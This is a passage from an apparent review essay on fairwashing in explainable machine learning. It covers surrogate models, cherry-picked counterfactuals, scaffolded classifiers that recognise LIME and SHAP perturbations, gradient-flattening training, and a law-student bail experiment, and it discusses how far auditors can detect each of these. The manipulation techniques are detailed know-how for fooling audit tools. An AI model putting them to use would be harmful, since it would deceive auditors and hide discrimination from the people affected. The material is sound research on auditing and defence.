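The curves looked much the same for people the surrogates had not been fitted to. This is because fitting a fairwashed surrogate is the same task as training a fair classifier, with the black box's decisions in place of the true outcomes, and classifiers usually carry over to new cases from the same source. According to Aïvodji and colleagues, an auditor who secretly prepares a second group of people would see a large drop in fidelity in only a fraction of cases.

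But their new people were drawn at random from the same dataset. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani found that ordinary explanations lost fidelity when applied to defendants from a different state, so a test on people from elsewhere would be harder to pass. Unfortunately, a surrogate that wasn't chosen to look fair might fail that test too.

Aïvodji and colleagues also asked what happens to a surrogate when the deployer updates the model. They fitted a surrogate to a neural network on Adult Income, limiting the difference between the surrogate's false-positive rates for men and women to 0.05. It had 95 percent fidelity to that network, and 94, 95 and 93 percent fidelity to three other kinds of model it had not been fitted to. In some other combinations, the surrogate did not transfer.

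Models trained on the same data often agree, so it is not surprising that a surrogate built for one can also fit another. If two models agree on 95 percent of cases, a surrogate with 95 percent fidelity to one must have at least 90 percent fidelity to the other. This is convenient for a deployer, who can update the model and keep the old explanation.

Because fidelity doesn't reveal fairwashing, the 2021 study proposes measuring how much fairwashing a deployer could do. This means finding the smallest gap among all surrogates of one type, such as logistic regressions, that reach a given fidelity. These surrogates are called the Rashomon set. If the smallest gap is close to the black box's gap, no surrogate of that type and fidelity can hide the bias. If it is much smaller, the risk of fairwashing is high. For neural networks, the range of gaps was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, consistent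 with the other experiments, in which fairwashing was easier on Adult Income.

An auditor can use this measure to see how little a fair-looking surrogate proves, but not whether a particular surrogate was fairwashed. The measure also requires the model's decisions and each person's group, which are all she needs to compute the model's own gap.

### When several explanations are true

A fairwashed surrogate gives wrong answers about some people, and someone may notice the errors. A deployer can avoid that risk by choosing, from several true explanations, one that makes the model look fairer than it is.

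A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned 5,000 euros more". Anyone who can query the model can check the explanation by resubmitting the case with that change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) notes that a single decision can have many such explanations, and that a varied set is often more informative than the one closest to the applicant's real situation. A deployer who shows only one must choose among them.

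Different explanation methods can also give conflicting results for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used LIME, SHAP and similar tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

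One of the paper's measures of agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. If LIME and SHAP each list five features and share three, their agreement is 0.6. If race is one of the two features that only SHAP lists, a deployer can report the LIME explanation, which leaves race out.

Honest analysts also lack a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. An outsider can't tell a deployer who picks LIME because its explanation omits race from an analyst who has always preferred LIME.

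*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways to exploit this without changing the model or its data. A deployer can switch to another explanation method, change the settings of the same method, or rerun a method that uses random numbers until it gives a convenient explanation.

Their example is a refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One counterfactual algorithm, SEDC, changed a single feature, the applicant's bank account. Another, WIT, changed all 14 features, including sex, and a third found no explanation. The mention of sex doesn't prove that the model used it, because an explanation that changes every feature doesn't show which ones mattered. But a deployer who wanted to keep sex out of the explanation had several alternatives. DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals, makes this even easier because the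 user can specify which features it may change. If sex isn't on that list, DiCE's explanations can't reveal discrimination by sex.

*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) tested whether such choices are available more widely, using over 192,000 explanations generated by 12 methods on 40 datasets. It found that a malicious user with several counterfactuals to choose from could both exclude and include particular features. Barocas (2019) warned in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that explanations built from a few selected features give decision makers "unchecked power".

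Choosing which explanation to give can do harm even when the model is fair. Goethals and colleagues imagine a company that gives the loan applicants it favors easy advice, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tells the others to double their income. The model applies the same standard to everyone, but only the favored applicants learn a practical way to get a different decision.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

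*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines this kind of selection. A deployer's models and explanation methods together produce a set of possible explanations for each person. The deployer also has a rule that ranks them, for example by how few features they change. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one.

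In one of their examples, a bank has refused a woman a loan. Here are two of the five counterfactuals that would have got her approved.

| | Income (€) | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 25,000 | F | Temporary | 30 | | |
| Explanation 1 | 28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Explanation 2 | 26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

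If the bank's rule is to change as few features as possible, it should report the explanation that changes her gender, and reporting the other one is cherry-picking. But the bank can look at the candidates before it announces a rule. The explanation that leaves her gender unchanged is slightly closer to her actual data when every feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Choosing the closest explanation is a reasonable rule, so the bank can claim to have followed it all along. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance.

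Under this definition, a deployer cherry-picks only if it breaks its own rule for choosing explanations. Because the definition doesn't cover rules that were bad from the start, Hinns and colleagues assume that the rule is sound and that the deployer set it before seeing the results. A bank that openly excludes every explanation that changes gender, and always reports the best of the rest, has not cherry-picked by this definition, though it hides just as much as a bank that has.

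How often an auditor can detect cherry-picking depends on what she can access. Hinns and colleagues tested this on the Adult Income dataset with a random forest and DiCE. Their hypothetical deployer secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

An auditor with full access has the model, the code, the random seeds and the stated rule, so she can rerun everything. When the deployer claimed to report the closest counterfactual, ten cases were enough to expose him because some of his explanations were not the closest. The same ten cases revealed no problem when he claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, because many explanations tied on that measure and he could usually find a fair-looking one among them. Of the first 100 cases, 8 revealed the manipulation.

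This result is more encouraging than Hinns and colleagues' conclusion that detection is extremely limited in practice. If 8 percent of cases expose the deployer, a random sample of 10 will miss him about 43 percent of the time, and a sample of 50 less than 2 percent of the time. But even the larger sample can't catch a deployer who tried several rules in private and announced the one that fitted.

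An auditor with partial access might have the code but not the random seeds. She can then only check whether the explanations look worse than they should. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other couldn't change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, and a smaller set of features can lead it to a short one sooner. A low average therefore doesn't show that a deployer was honest.

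The auditor might do better with a simpler test, counting how often the explanations change sex, relationship or marital status. If ordinary runs regularly changed these attributes, a set of 500 explanations that never did would look odd. The deployer could answer that he reports only changes an applicant can make, but the auditor would then at least know what he had left out.

Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only the explanations cannot detect manipulation unless something limits which models and methods the deployer could have used. A claim about the model can provide such a limit. Suppose a bank says its model is linear, but in its explanations it advises women to earn more and men to earn less. A linear model without a combined term for sex and income cannot produce both pieces of advice, so the auditor knows the bank's account is false.

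### Selection and simplification

Every useful explanation leaves something out, and much of this is harmless. Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs* that scientists distort their models on purpose, a practice called idealisation. For example, a physicist can give a good explanation of a stone falling from a table using a model that falsely assumes there is no air resistance. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) likewise argues that having several counterfactuals for one decision is "not necessarily problematic". However, Sullivan also finds that the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods fail as idealisations in their present form.

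An explanation of a model can leave out details that wouldn't change anyone's verdict on the model, just as a physics calculation can ignore air resistance when including it would barely change the answer. For example, a bank might cite a woman's income to explain why it refused her a loan. Omitting a minor effect of her time at her address simplifies the explanation, but omitting that she would have got the loan as a man changes people's verdict on the model.

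Whether it is misleading to filter out an explanation also depends on what the reader wants to know. An applicant who asks what to do next has little use for advice to change sex, so a bank may reasonably leave it out of her letter. An auditor who asks whether the model discriminates needs that explanation, so filtering it out of the audit is misleading.

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intent. Goethals and colleagues focus on providers who knowingly serve themselves, and set aside those who choose badly by accident. They also consider a well-meaning provider who withholds explanations that might reinforce a stereotype, and doubt that an unregulated company should have the authority to do so. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, includes unintentional deception, which can come from a method's limitations or the reader's own biases. Lakkaraju and Bastani's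 definition does not require intent either. This wider view suits an auditor better, though intent matters more when deciding on a punishment.

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) avoids the question of motive by comparing the deployer's explanation with one from a reference method the reader trusts, such as LIME. This comparison detects an invented explanation, but it misses a deployer who runs LIME 20 times and reports only the most convenient result, because the auditor still sees a real LIME explanation.

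## Models built to look fair to LIME and SHAP

An auditor who distrusts the deployer's choice of explanation can run LIME or SHAP herself. The deployer can no longer choose what she sees, but he can change the model. Slack and colleagues showed how to build a scaffolded classifier designed to look fair under LIME and SHAP, and tested how well it works.

### Why the artificial cases stand out

Slack and colleagues imitated LIME's altered copies of real cases by adding a random number, usually between −2 and 2, to each feature. If the data record race as 0 or 1, a copy can have a race value of 0.63, which no real defendant has. The copies also lose the correlations in the real data. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that LIME draws each feature independently, so a copy can describe a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

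In these experiments, SHAP's background sample consisted of ten averages, each taken over a cluster of similar cases. An altered copy of a defendant's record could therefore combine the defendant's real age with an average number of arrests, such as 2.7.

To see how different the copies were, Slack and colleagues compressed the COMPAS defendants and their LIME copies into two dimensions and plotted them together. Even with so much information thrown away, the two sets of points had clearly different distributions. A deployer has real cases of his own and can produce as many copies as he likes, so he can train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. The scaffolded classifier $e$ then combines this detector with the biased model $f$ and an innocent rule $\psi$:

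$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks artificial.}\end{cases}$$

The deployer uses $f$ to make decisions about real people, but LIME and SHAP get nearly all their information from $\psi$. An auditor may therefore run either tool correctly, with no interference from the deployer, and still get an explanation of a rule that the deployer never applies to anyone.

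LaundryML's rule lists make the same predictions as the black box for most real people, whereas LIME's explanation of a scaffolded classifier can be accurate for the artificial cases but wrong for the real ones.

*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) compares the trick to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions when it recognised a laboratory test. The paper proposes that explanation methods use artificial cases that look more like real data.

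### A toy case

The detector doesn't have to be perfect. Let race $r$ and an innocent feature $u$ each be 0 or 1. The biased model outputs $r$ and the innocent rule outputs $u$. Suppose the detector recognises a share $q$ of the artificial inputs, and that chance alone determines which ones. The average answer to an artificial input is then

$$(1-q)\,r+q\,u.$$

LIME fits a linear formula to the answers, and this formula is already linear, so the coefficient on race is about $1-q$ and the coefficient on the innocent feature is about $q$. With $q=0.3$, LIME still ranks race first, by 0.7 to 0.3, but with $q=0.8$ it ranks the innocent feature first, by 0.8 to 0.2. The ranking flips at $q=0.5$. The decisions about real people are the same for every value of $q$, as long as the detector never misclassifies a real person as artificial.

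Garreau and von Luxburg prove two results that lead to the same answer. LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each, and a feature a model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Race therefore gets $(1-q)\times 1$ from the biased model and $q\times 0$ from the innocent rule.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Recognition doesn't depend on an input's features or on how close it is to the real case.
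- LIME uses enough artificial inputs for the randomness to average out, and doesn't shrink the coefficients towards zero.
- Race and the innocent feature have the same scale, and both vary among the artificial inputs without always moving together.
- LIME works with the features' original values. Garreau and von Luxburg analyse the default version, which first sorts each continuous feature into ranges, while Slack and colleagues turned this sorting off. Explanations add up in both versions, because the coefficients of a least-squares fit are always a weighted sum of the answers.

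The assumption about random recognition is the least realistic. A detector will more easily miss a copy that closely resembles a real person.

### The experiments

Slack and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, Communities and Crime, and German Credit. Their biased models classified every case by race alone in COMPAS and in Communities and Crime, and by gender alone in German Credit.

The innocent rule relied on a decoy, a feature meant to replace the sensitive feature in the explanation. For COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, the researchers invented decoys uncorrelated with race. For German Credit, they used an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. They built the classifiers on 90 percent of each dataset and ran LIME and SHAP on the other 10 percent, which was only about 100 applicants for German Credit.

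The table gives the share of these cases in which the sensitive feature lost first place in the explanation.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

Under LIME, the sensitive feature came second or third only about as often as any other feature. When there were two decoys, they took the top two places in nearly every LIME explanation. For one COMPAS defendant, the coefficient on race went from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42, as the toy case predicts when the detector recognises almost everything.

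The SHAP results are weaker than they look because an auditor would normally read more than one explanation. With one decoy on COMPAS, race still ranked first in 16 percent of cases. An auditor who read ten SHAP explanations of randomly chosen defendants would have about an 83 percent chance of finding at least one that ranked race first, or about 98 percent with two decoys. The paper's SHAP figures contradict the claim in its introduction that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important for any test case.

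Moving the sensitive feature out of first place in an explanation is also a weak test of an attack, because Lakkaraju and Bastani's simplified regulator would still reject a model whose explanation listed race second. Even with race gone from the list, a bail model that seems to decide everything by a meaningless invented feature would do little to reassure her. But the innocent rule can use any feature in the data, as it did for German Credit, and a deployer who wanted approval would presumably choose a respectable one such as prior arrests.

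### Why two decoys worked less well against SHAP

With two decoys, the innocent rule outputs 1 if exactly one of them is present. Slack and colleagues attribute SHAP's better performance here to its requirement that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP tends to spread it over several.

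In the toy case, suppose every feature averages 0.5 in the background sample, the defendant's race is coded 1, and the innocent rule would also give this defendant a 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 among the features. With one decoy, race gets $(1-q)/2$ and the decoy gets $q/2$, so the decoy outranks race once $q$ exceeds one half, as it did with LIME.

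With two decoys that vary independently, neither is informative without the other. SHAP therefore splits their credit equally, and each gets $q/4$. Race now keeps first place until

$$\frac{1-q}{2}=\frac{q}{4},\qquad\text{that is, } q=\frac23.$$

A second decoy lets the deployer give a more complicated false account of the model's decisions, but each decoy is then given less weight in the explanation. The detector therefore has to recognise two thirds of the artificial inputs instead of half.

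The same requirement, that the attributions add up to the real prediction, causes trouble when the innocent rule disagrees with that prediction. Suppose the detector catches every artificial input, the defendant gets a 1 because of race, and the innocent rule would have given a 0. The innocent rule can't account for the 1, so the Shapley formula divides it equally among all the features. If there are ten, each gets an extra 0.1, including race. This may be why race remained faintly visible in the paper's example SHAP explanation but vanished from the LIME one.

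### How accurate the recognition has to be

Slack and colleagues also built COMPAS classifiers with detectors of varying accuracy. They rated each detector by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of artificial inputs it catches with the share of inputs it flags that really are artificial. With poor detectors, both LIME and SHAP ranked race first. LIME's explanations held up until the score reached about 0.8 and then failed abruptly. SHAP's began to change at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

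Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and found almost the same pattern, with LIME beginning to fail above 0.75 and SHAP at around 0.5. They mostly reused the original code, so their result shows that the code does what the 2020 paper reports, but it is not an independent test of the idea.

LIME seems to have done better than the toy case would suggest. If half the test inputs are artificial, a detector that catches half of them and raises no false alarms has an F1 score of 0.67, and in the toy case the ranking should already have flipped by that point. LIME probably did better because the detector tends to miss the copies closest to the real case, which look the most real and which LIME weights most heavily. F1 is also an imperfect guide to $q$, since a useless detector that labels everything artificial would score 0.67 on the same test.

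### What the manipulation costs the deployer

On real cases, the classifiers built to fool LIME always gave the same decision as the biased model. Those built to fool SHAP matched it on 91 percent of cases in COMPAS, 80 percent in German Credit and 75 percent in Communities and Crime. SHAP's artificial inputs keep some of a real person's values, so they are probably harder to distinguish from real data, and the detector makes more mistakes in both directions. When it mistakes a real person's data for an artificial input, the classifier applies the innocent rule to that person.

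The match rates may understate how common these mistakes are. If a decoy is present in half the cases, the innocent rule agrees with the biased model half the time by chance. A 75 percent match would then mean that the detector misclassified about half of the real communities. A bank that decided that many cases by an irrelevant feature would lose money, so it would use such a model only if it strongly wanted to discriminate or to get the model approved.

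The deployer also has to guess which tool the auditor will use, because classifiers built against LIME did not work against SHAP, and those built against SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing a tool's settings helped the auditor much less than switching tools. The manipulation of LIME worked equally well when the researchers changed how LIME measures distance or the width that determines which copies count as close. The manipulation of SHAP worked equally well with 5 or 15 background clusters, although the deployer had prepared for 10, and even better with a background of all zeros.

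Comparing the decisions by group would still reveal the bias. The original models gave one group every favourable decision and the other group none, a parity gap of 1. The versions built against LIME matched the original models' decisions on every test case, so they had the same gap. For the versions built against SHAP, the earlier inequality between fidelity and the gap limits how much the gap could shrink. In COMPAS, 49 percent of defendants belong to the smaller group, so disagreeing with the original model on 9 percent of cases can remove at most about 18 percentage points of the gap, leaving at least 81. In German Credit, where 31 percent of applicants are women, at least 35 points must remain.

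The experiments therefore don't show how well the method would hide a more ordinary bias. To pass both kinds of check, a deployer would need a model that used race only a little, or for only a few people. Slack and colleagues did not test such a model, though it should be easier to scaffold because there would be less reliance on race to hide.

The same researchers later extended the idea to counterfactual explanations. Slack describes a model that tells a refused applicant to earn 1,000 dollars more a year, while someone who knows about the manipulation needs only 10 dollars more. The manipulation works because a search for the smallest change that would reverse the refusal can give different answers when it starts from slightly different points. The deployer trains the model so that ordinary searches produce similar, fair-looking advice.

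### Gradient explanations

Some other explanation methods use a model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. A large gradient on gender suggests that gender matters to the decision. These methods are popular for neural networks and usually require access to the model's internals. Slack and colleagues left open whether gradient-based methods could be manipulated too, and two papers published in 2020 showed that they can.

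Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, start with a bank that scores loan applicants by

$$0.9\times\text{gender}+0.1\times\text{income},$$

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. Income can add at most 0.1, so every man scores above zero and every woman below. The gradient of this score consists of the two weights, and gender has 90 percent of the total.

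Now the bank adds a third feature, the tax that each applicant paid. Tax is always 40 percent of income, so $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{tax}$ is zero for everyone. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing anybody's score:

$$0.9\times\text{gender}+400.1\times\text{income}-1000\times\text{tax}.$$

For an applicant with an income of 0.5 and tax of 0.2, the two financial terms are 200.05 and −200. They add up to 0.05, the same amount income contributed before. But gender's share of the weights has dropped from 90 percent to less than 0.1 percent, so the explanation makes the bank's decision look almost entirely financial. Marginal SHAP would be misleading in the same way, because its attributions also grow with the weights.

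The bank has left the weight on gender at 0.9 and obscured it with two larger terms. An auditor who knew the tax rule could cancel those terms and recover the original formula, though this would be much harder with a neural network and hundreds of features. The example uses synthetic data. Anders and colleagues first tried the method on two real credit datasets but found that they could not publish the results under the datasets' licences.

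They prove a general version of the result. Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than there are features. In the bank's case there are three features but only two directions, because tax follows from income. Training fixes a model's slope only in the directions in which the data vary, so a deployer can choose the slope in every other direction. If the data vary in $d$ directions and there are $D$ features, then for any classifier there is another that gives the same output on all the data and whose gradient explanation differs from any chosen target by a mean squared error of at most

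$$\frac{d}{D}.$$

This assumes that explanation values lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The result is much stronger for images than for most tables of personal data. For small pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each, Anders and colleagues used $d=30$, so the bound is about 0.04. For a table of 20 features that all vary separately, the bound is 1, which allows any error. In the bank's example it is still 0.67, and the manipulation succeeds there because the deployer can make the extra weights as large as he likes.

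For neural networks, Anders and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the original network's outputs while making its explanation of every picture resemble a target image of the number 42. The explanations scored around 0.8 against the target on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The new networks lost at most about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy on handwritten digits and clothing, and between 0.4 and 0.9 points on CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs. A single manipulated network distorted the explanations from several gradient methods.

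An explanation that reads "42" for a picture of a shoe proves that someone controls the explanation, but the example doesn't involve discrimination. The paper's only example that does is the bank's three-feature formula.

### Flattening the slope on gender

Gender and race have a property that makes their gradients easier to manipulate than the bank's example suggests. If the data code gender as 0 or 1, no real applicant has a value in between. A model can therefore be flat near 0 and near 1 and climb steeply in the middle. The function

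$$h(s)=3s^2-2s^3$$

rises from 0 to 1 as $s$ goes from 0 to 1, but its slope, $6s(1-s)$, is zero at both ends. A model with this term would treat men and women very differently, and the gradient on gender would be zero for every real person.

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, trained neural networks towards this kind of flatness. They took a network that already worked and continued its training with an additional penalty. If $L$ is the ordinary prediction error, $x_{i,s}$ is person $i$'s value of the sensitive feature and $n$ is the number of people, the new objective is

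$$L+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,s}}\right|.$$

The first term keeps the predictions accurate. The second penalises the network whenever a slight change in someone's sensitive feature would change the error, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is a single network, without the separate detector that an auditor could find in the code of a scaffolded classifier.

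They tested this on Adult Income, German Credit, COMPAS and a banking dataset, with sensitive features that included age, gender, race and marital status. Although the penalty applied only to the gradient, the sensitive feature became less important under six explanation methods, including versions of LIME and SHAP. In the Adult Income training data, LIME placed gender among the five most important features for about 4,029 people before the retraining and about 29 after it. For SHAP, the number fell from about 3,821 to nearly zero. The effect also held for people who were not in the training data.

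Dimanov and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but on new cases it averaged between 2.2 and 5.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset and feature, which a bank would probably notice. The retrained network also gave a different decision from the original in 7 to 19 percent of cases, with the highest rates on COMPAS. Because the model is noticeably different, the change in its explanations might partly reflect a real change in how it makes decisions.

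The paper argues that the retrained networks still seemed to get some information from the sensitive feature, because they were more accurate than networks trained with that feature held constant. This is a little surprising, since proxies usually reveal much of the same information.

Some of their other results suggest that the networks did come to rely on gender less. One of the six methods, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a line from a reference case to the real one. On a line from $s=0$ to $s=1$, the sum would equal the whole rise in $h$, however flat the ends were. Yet gender also dropped to near the bottom of the ranking under this method. A smaller real effect of gender can explain that drop, whereas flatness at the real cases can't easily do so.

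The effect on fairness was just as mixed. Dimanov and colleagues compared the original and retrained networks on six measures, including demographic parity, for ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature. Some networks became more unfair, some became less unfair, and others hardly changed, so a deployer who used this method to hide discrimination might accidentally reduce it.

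## The bail experiment with law students

A misleading explanation is useful to a deployer only if the people who read it approve the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether law students would approve a bail model that openly discriminates by race and gender after reading such an explanation. Their experiment is the most direct evidence for the third premise, that people trust a biased model because of its explanation.

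### The students' lists and the model

All 47 participants were law students. Sixteen claimed in-depth knowledge of how judges make bail decisions, and the other 31 claimed at least some familiarity. In the first phase, each student reviewed 37 facts recorded about defendants and marked which ones a bail model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender were clearly the two features the students most wanted left out. The two they most wanted included were prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court.

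Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Defendants counted as risky if they had fled or committed a new crime.

The model classified 83.28 percent of the defendants in the test set correctly. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of defendants who were risky. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that if fewer than 5 percent of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time.

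### Three explanations of one model

Lakkaraju and Bastani made the explanations with a modified version of MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations). Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. MUSE describes a black box with nested if-then rules. An outer condition picks out a group, such as defendants charged with a felony, and the inner rules give the labels within that group.

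The program first lists candidate conditions that are true of a reasonable number of cases (at least 1 percent in the original study). It then searches for the set of rules $R$ with the highest score

$$\lambda_1 f_1(R)+\lambda_2 f_2(R)+\lambda_3 f_3(R)+\lambda_4 f_4(R)+\lambda_5 f_5(R).$$

The term $f_5$ rewards agreement with the black box. The other four reward using few conditions, keeping the features that define the groups out of the inner rules, having few cases where several rules apply, and covering many cases with at least one rule. The weights $\lambda_i$ set the importance of each term. The set must also stay within fixed limits, which were 20 rules, 7 conditions in a row and 5 groups in the original study. Finding the best set would take too long, so the program starts with one good rule and improves the set by exchanging and removing rules.

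Lakkaraju and Bastani needed only two small changes to make MUSE produce misleading explanations. They deleted every candidate condition that mentioned a prohibited feature, so the search could never choose one. They also added a sixth term, $\lambda_6 f_6(R)$, where $f_6$ counts how many of the desired features appear in the rules. Neither change requires access to the black box's internals. They built the biased model with the same program, fitting it to the defendants' real outcomes instead of another model's predictions.

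The researchers produced three explanations of this model by changing the lists of prohibited and desired features. The first left out all four features the students had singled out and had a fidelity of 97.3 percent. The second included all four and reached 98.9 percent. The third, designed to be the most persuasive, left out race and gender but included jail terms and missed court dates, and had a fidelity of 98.2 percent.

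The table shows some of the model's rules beside some from the third explanation. The rules in a row don't correspond to each other.

| Biased model | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|
| **If African American:** | **If charged with a felony:** |
| Pays no rent and is male → risky | Has missed court and has a prior arrest → risky |
| Has no partner at home and no college → risky | Has active crime status, no house and no children → risky |
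| **If not African American:** | **If charged with a misdemeanour, with more than one prior arrest:** |
| Has a prior felony and active crime status → risky | Has been in jail → risky |
| Has no prior convictions → not risky | Has children, a spouse and a house → not risky |
| **Anyone else** → not risky | **Anyone else** → not risky |

The two sets of rules can disagree about the people a lawyer would worry about. One example is a 24-year-old Black man on a low wage who has no children and no criminal record, pays no rent and faces a misdemeanour charge. The model labels him risky, but none of the explanation's rules does. The explanation matched the model's labels for 98.2 percent of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the test data, so at most about 140 of them can have been like him.

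Part of the high fidelity may come from the last line of the table. Both sets of rules label a defendant "not risky" when no other rule applies, so they agree about everyone their other rules don't cover. If the model labelled only 5 percent of defendants risky, an explanation that labelled nobody risky would have 95 percent fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report what share of defendants the model labelled risky.

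### The verdicts

In the second phase, 41 of the students took part online. Lakkaraju and Bastani randomly assigned each student to see either the model's own rules or one of the three explanations. They warned everyone beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal, and set no time limit. They then asked the students whether, based on the explanation, they would trust the underlying model "enough to deploy it". The students had to answer yes or no and give their reasons.

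| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Shown | Shown | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Absent | Absent | 70% |
| Explanation with only the desired pair | Absent | Shown | 88% |

Removing race and gender made by far the largest difference. It raised approval from 10 to 88 percent when the desired features were present, and from 9.1 to 70 percent when they were absent. Fidelity can't explain this pattern, because students trusted the explanation with the highest fidelity of the three least. The reasons they wrote down were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

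Lakkaraju and Bastani regard the results as support for their simplified regulator, who trusts a model only if its explanation includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. Three of the four verdicts fit. But this regulator would have rejected the explanation with none of the four features, and 70 percent of the students who saw it approved the model. The students seem to have been easier to satisfy than the theory assumed. If so, a deployer may only need to remove the prohibited features from the explanation, without adding any desired ones.

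### What the small numbers can support

The paper doesn't report group sizes, significance tests or confidence intervals. The percentages suggest groups of about 8 to 11 people, and the counts that fit best are 1 of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9. The last could also be 7 of 8, but 8 of 9 fits the paper's claim that the misleading explanation made trust 9.8 times as likely. The groups then add up to 40 people, or 39 with the alternative, rather than 41. No four groups totaling 41 people would give all four percentages, so one or two answers are probably missing.

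The calculations below use these implied counts and are not Lakkaraju and Bastani's. The intervals are exact 95 percent intervals (the Clopper–Pearson method).

| What participants saw | Implied count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1 of 11 | 0.2% to 41% |
| Explanation with all four features | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
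| Explanation with only the desired pair | 8 of 9 | 52% to 99.7% |

The intervals are very wide, but the top one and the bottom one don't overlap. Fisher's exact test compares these two groups directly. Together they contain 20 people, 9 of whom said yes. If the material they saw made no difference, every way of distributing those 9 people between the two groups would be equally likely, and there are 167,960 ways. Only 155 of them give a split as improbable as the observed one or more so, counting both directions. The p-value is therefore

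$$\frac{155}{167{,}960}\approx 0.0009.$$

The missing answers can't overturn this result. Even if one or two more people had answered and all had gone against it, the p-value would stay below 0.01. The p-value is about 0.008 for the comparison between the explanation with none of the four features and the model itself, and about 0.001 for the comparison between the two explanations that included the desired features, one with race and gender and one without.

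The size of the effect is much less certain. If one more person had approved the model after seeing its rules, the ratio of 9.8 would have fallen to 4.9. The data also don't show that the desired features helped. The difference between 70 and 88 percent has a p-value of about 0.6, so it could easily be due to chance, although Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that the desired features probably caused it.

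### Students as experts

Lakkaraju and Bastani call their participants domain experts from law and criminal justice, but all of them were students, and the 16 with in-depth knowledge had assessed their own knowledge. This matters because students can judge cases differently from judges. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same legal case to 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools, varying the law and how sympathetic a party was. The judges' decisions depended strongly on sympathy and not on the law, while the opposite was true of the students' decisions. The two groups also differed in which documents they looked at and what reasons they wrote.

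Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, plausibly generalise to judging. By that standard, the bail experiment can't predict how judges would react. If students hold more firmly than judges to formal rules, they may also be quicker to reject a model for using a forbidden feature. Judges would then approve of the openly biased model more often, and hiding race would have a smaller effect on them. This is a guess, and judges could just as well be more suspicious than students of an explanation that looks too clean.

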